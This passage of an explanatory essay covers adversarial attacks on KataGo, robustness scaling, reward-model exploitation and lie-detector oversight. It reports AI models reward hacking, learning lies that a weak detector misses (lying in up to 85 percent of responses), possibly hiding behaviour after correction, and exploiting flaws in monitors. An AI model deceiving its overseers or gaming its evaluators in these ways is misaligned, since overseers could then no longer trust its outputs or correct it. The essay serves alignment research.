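The team also tracked the transformer and a comparable convolutional network during self-play training. As each became stronger at Go, it became more vulnerable to the original cyclic adversary, so more self-play did not correct the error, at least over the range the team tested. This evidence against self-play is indirect, because the team did not train an equally strong program by another method, and the cause could lie in deep learning more generally.

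The attacks used in training may also have been too similar. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* wondered whether KataGo had one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove, or so many that someone could always find another exploit. The evidence falls between the two, because new attacks kept appearing, but all except the gift attack were versions of the cyclic one. A defender might therefore need to train against a wide variety of loops, rather than against endless unrelated tricks.

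The team therefore suggests developing more efficient ways to find attacks, which would let a defender train against many more of them. It also suggests training with a varied population of opponents, which might expose errors that self-play misses. A program could also keep learning while attackers study it, so that they could no longer practise against a fixed opponent.

### KataGo in 2026

The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024. A larger and stronger series was already appearing that month, but the team did not test it because they would have had to do more work on their attack software. KataGo has changed considerably since. Its training site lists a strong new network from March 2026 and a larger one from April, which the project also began using to generate self-play games.

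KataGo's release notes for May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers. KataGo has since released transformer networks for general use. AI Sensei, a game-analysis service that has adopted them, says in *Transformers are here* that they give significantly stronger analysis and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

There appears to be no published test of these 2025 and 2026 networks against cyclic or gift attacks, so it is unknown whether the networks still lose to them. The ratings on KataGo's training site don't answer this, because they come from games between KataGo networks. Shin Jin-seo's handicap win doesn't answer it either, because he completed it by ordinary play. The new transformers differ from the small one that Tseng's team beat, but that defeat is a good reason not to assume that the change of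 design has fixed the flaw.

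## What the Go results imply for deployment and alignment

KataGo's losses matter outside Go only if other advanced AI systems are likely to have the same kind of weakness. The argument that they are is that if great skill and a narrow task both make a system easier to protect, Go programs should be among the most robust AI systems. Since Go programs are exploitable, less skilled systems with messier tasks should be even easier to exploit.

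FAR.AI chose Go partly because its researchers expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay FAR.AI published in March 2023, explains that they expected this partly because the programs search ahead and partly because withstanding an opponent is their main purpose, whereas for a chatbot it is one aim among many.

But some features of Go help the attacker. KataGo learned only from self-play, whereas a language model learns from text by millions of people who argue with and deceive one another, so its training may leave fewer gaps. Broad training does not guarantee robustness, though. Image classifiers learn from photographs of the real world, yet researchers have known since 2013 that tiny changes to an image can fool them. According to the FAR.AI essay, a leading defence from 2022 could guarantee correct answers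 on only 54.6 percent of a standard test when an attacker made changes too small for people to see. That is lower than the 62 percent a 2012 system scored on the unaltered images.

A company that runs an AI system online can also deny attackers the unlimited practice they had against KataGo. It can limit attempts, watch for suspicious ones and update the system when an attack succeeds. These measures are less effective once a developer releases a model for download, because attackers can then practise on a private copy. They also help less if an attack developed on one system works on another, as the KataGo adversary's few wins against Leela Zero suggest it might.

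Some failures also do more harm than others. A Go program that loses its ring usually loses the game, but many errors in other settings are only a nuisance. The essay's hypothetical example is a self-driving car trained to earn 1 point for reaching its destination, earn 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and lose 10 for crashing. Someone could use the stickers to waste the passengers' time, but crashing would still be the car's worst option.

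The Go results are therefore a good reason to look for hidden weaknesses in other systems, but they show little about how much effort it would take to exploit them or how much harm would follow. Tests on other games would help show how far the result extends. The essay proposes attacking Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, and DeepNash, a Stratego program trained by a different method from ordinary self-play.

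### The advice on deployment

In 2023, Gleave and colleagues advised against using AI for now in any security-critical setting, where someone stands to gain by finding a flaw. They urged "serious caution" in safety-critical settings, where an unintended failure could hurt people, because real conditions always differ somewhat from training. They also said that adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail, is essential before any high-stakes use.

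The first recommendation came late, because AI was already in use where an adversary might be at work. FAR.AI's 2024 study *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* lists algorithmic trading, intrusion detection and intelligence analysis as examples. The recommendation also doesn't account for the weaknesses of the alternatives to AI. Fraudsters trick human clerks, and most ordinary software has security flaws. The FAR.AI essay accepts the comparison with software, but adds that breaking into a major operating system is beyond most attackers, while exploiting a machine-learning system is often "alarmingly easy." A more useful rule would be to compare the resources an attack takes with what the attacker could gain, and the AI's weaknesses with those of whatever it replaces.

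The Go results support adversarial testing most directly. Years of ordinary play had not revealed the cyclic weakness, but a program trained to look for flaws found it. Failing to find a flaw is much weaker evidence than finding one, because another attack may still succeed, as happened with the nine-round defender. Pelrine's later work, listed on his profile, *Kellin Pelrine*, has repeatedly found that the safeguards of leading language models fail under deliberate attack.

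### Failures without an attacker

The advice about safety-critical uses concerns systems that fail without an opponent. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied such failures in 18 language models from leading companies. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped the questions into sets of four close variants.

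The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100 percent when the scoring allowed several tries. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8 percent. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴).

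These scores measure reliability, which is different from robustness as the Go experiments tested it. Nobody chose questions during the test to make a particular model fail, so an attacker might cause far more errors than the scores suggest. However, the team kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so error rates on everyday simple questions are probably lower. The result still supports caution, because a user who checks a model once on an easy task may see a success that the model can't repeat.

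Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. If a language model misreads a picture, its extra reasoning may build on a wrong description, much as KataGo's search relies on the network that misjudges the ring.

### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

If robustness improved as fast as capability, the weaknesses might disappear without special effort. The March 2023 essay proposed measuring how quickly each improves as models grow. The gap between them would widen if robustness improved more slowly than capability, and eventually close if it improved faster.

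In an early study from 2024, FAR.AI trained language models of different sizes from one family for tasks such as spotting spam, then attacked them by adding ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. Larger models tended to resist the attacks better, but the effect was weak. Chance differences between training runs could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes a tenfold increase. Size mattered more once the models had trained on attacks. Larger models then learned from fewer examples, and only the larger ones became better at resisting a kind of attack they had not trained on.

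Later results also depend on the test. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports tests in which researchers randomly changed how text is split into tokens. On one multilingual set of questions, performance fell by 14.65 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and by 10.84 percent for one with 14 billion. The larger model did modestly better, but random changes are easier to withstand than changes chosen by an attacker.

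*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) makes the strongest case for scale. It combines a mathematical result with tests of 21 language models that had to learn a task from their prompt while someone tampered with it. Models that scored below about 70 percent without tampering withstood almost none, and larger models generally withstood more, although a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 7-billion-parameter one. In this setting a model needs capability to be robust at all, which is compatible with Pelrine's argument from Go because he claims only that capability is not enough.

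Longer reasoning can help too. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models more computing power to reason before answering. The success rate of many attacks then fell toward zero, even though the team had not trained the models against them, but some attacks did not follow this pattern. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu and Xiang (2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models, but only if the attacker cannot see the reasoning. When the attacker can see it, more reasoning makes the models less robust, perhaps because forbidden information has more places to appear in a longer text.

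*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra computation helps most when an attack resembles something in the model's training, so models that are already robust gain the most. This explanation also fits Go, where extra search helped the nine-round defender against the atari adversary far more than it had helped KataGo before any adversarial training.

These studies use different attacks and different measures of success, so their results can't be combined into one rate of improvement. They are evidence against the idea that size or reasoning reliably removes such weaknesses, but they don't establish that robustness generally lags behind capability, since the two rose together in several of the tests.

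### How training finds a helper's errors

The Go results also bear on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. People can't judge every answer a model gives during training, so developers often train another model to do it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

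Training makes high-scoring answers more common, whatever the reason for the score. Suppose the reward model scores confident answers with invented sources too highly. When the main model produces one by chance, the high score makes similar answers more likely in the next round of training. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires no intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scored well, just as the adversary's training reinforced whatever beat a frozen KataGo.

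A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, shows how quickly rare errors can take over. The main model writes N answers and the helper picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 answer in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score, and that the helper scores all the others correctly. The helper then picks a bad answer whenever the N answers include at least one of these:

P(bad answer chosen) = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

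| Answers to choose from (N) | Chance of choosing a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

The helper scores 99.9 percent of answers correctly in every row, but choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger pool makes it more likely that the helper overrated the chosen answer. To keep that risk at 1 percent with 1,000 answers, overrated answers would have to be as rare as about 1 in 100,000. The risk can be higher in reinforcement learning, which also changes the main model so that it produces overrated answers more often. It can be lower if people correct the helper in time.

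FAR.AI found this kind of exploitation in *Avoiding AI Deception*, an experiment with a lie detector as the helper. When the detector caught only about 35 percent of lies, models that trained by trying out their own answers learned to lie in ways it missed, and they ended up lying in about 85 percent of responses. When it caught more than 75 percent, the rate of lying dropped substantially, to as low as 7 percent.

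Making a helper model, such as a reward model, bigger may not be enough to make it robust. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from one series, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The middle one was generally the most robust, and attacks that insert a sentence into the text worked better as the models grew.

### The case for fault-tolerant alignment

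*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* discusses the helper problem at length, though its argument is FAR.AI's rather than Pelrine's own. It rates five approaches to alignment by how capable the main system would be of exploiting its helper and how strongly training would push it to do so.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
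| Training on a reward model's scores, as in RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight: AI helps people judge work that is hard to check | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning: copying examples of good behaviour | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification: a model consults copies of itself, and a new model imitates the result | High | Low | Medium |
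| Auditing tools: testing or inspecting the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are subjective, but the reasoning is clear. The first two approaches reward the main system for a high score from the helper. Imitation gives the system no score to inflate, but limits it to roughly human performance. If an auditing tool checks a system only once, training can't exploit the tool's errors. But if the system fails, the laboratory will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt is another chance to pass by the tool's mistake, much like a larger N in the example above.

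One response is to make the helpers robust. The essay gives this a 20 percent chance of succeeding before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), a 45 percent chance of succeeding only afterwards, and a 35 percent chance of never succeeding. Success here is a low standard, requiring only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These figures are personal estimates from 2023, and they imply an 80 percent chance that helpers will still be vulnerable when transformative AI arrives, which is when people will most need them.

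The essay therefore favors fault-tolerant alignment, which is meant to limit the damage an exploited helper can do. Developers could stop the main system from querying any helper that its training doesn't require. They could also use several different kinds of helpers, so that one may flag a problem when another fails. If two helpers each missed 1 bad answer in 1,000 independently, both would miss only 1 in a million. But according to the essay, attacks often transfer between systems, so real helpers may miss the same answers more often than independent ones would.

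Another proposal is to return the main system periodically to an earlier version and train it again with the corrected helper. This could work even if an attack fooled the helper once, as long as the same attack didn't fool it again. The nine rounds of Go training suggest a limit, since after each correction a new variation on the same attack was still possible.

### Can people correct the helper in time?

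In the online discussion of the essay, one commenter disagreed that ordinary RLHF needs a robust reward model, because developers can keep collecting human judgements while the main model trains. If the main model starts to exploit an error in the reward model, people mark down the bad answers and the reward model learns from those judgements. It only has to be right about the answers the main model currently gives. On this view, poor robustness amounts to poor sample efficiency, meaning that the reward model needs more human judgements to learn the same thing. Larger models tend to need fewer, so the problem should shrink as models grow.

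The essay's author accepted that human correction makes RLHF fail more gradually. But if people had to correct most exploits one by one, the number of extra judgements could be enormous, and the main model might find exploits faster than people could respond. The author worried most that training might briefly reward harmful behaviour, and that later corrections might teach the model to hide the behaviour better instead of removing it. The commenter thought such errors were mostly harmless and that companies would fix them early because they make products worse.

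The objection is strong where people can recognise a bad answer, which covers much of what companies use RLHF for. It fails where the answer fools people too, because more judgements of the same quality would only reinforce the mistake. The commenter accepted that people must be hard to fool, but treated this as a different problem.

The commenter also pointed to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The author suspected DPO would make reward hacking less visible without removing it. *Avoiding AI Deception* gives this some support. Models trained with DPO lied about half as often, on average, as those that learned by trying out their own answers, but some still lied in up to 65 percent of responses.

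### Lie detectors as a test case

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested whether a lie detector stays effective as the model it monitors grows. The detector reads the model's internal activity and flags responses that look deceptive. An expensive, trusted reviewer judges the flagged responses, and a cheaper reviewer who is easier to fool judges the rest. Larger models could have made this oversight more or less effective, since they give the detector clearer signals but are also better at exploiting its mistakes.

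The clearer signals had the larger effect. With the detector set to catch 99 percent of lies, undetected deception fell from 34 percent in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14 percent in one with 405 billion. This is good evidence against the idea that more capable models always get further ahead of the tools used to oversee them. But 14 percent is still far more than the 1 percent of lies that the detector missed in the training data, as one would expect if training favours the lies it misses.

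The method was brittle to changes in the detector's training data. When set to catch 90 percent of lies, the detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of honest responses from a Llama model and 1.9 percent from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other datasets let through no more deception, but they wrongly flagged 3.7 to 14 percent of honest Llama responses, and one dataset produced rates of 43 to 67 percent for Qwen. At those rates, the trusted reviewer has to check so much honest work that the method saves little. The experiment was also easier than many real cases, because anyone who read the conversation could have spotted the lie.

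Other researchers have found a similar split between familiar and unfamiliar lies. The UK AI Security Institute reports that four kinds of detector improved with model capability across 31 models that had been told to lie. On models trained to hold hidden beliefs, every detector that relied on the model's internal activity or word probabilities did much worse. Anthropic trained models to recognise their own lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.95 on the kinds of lies they had trained on, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.
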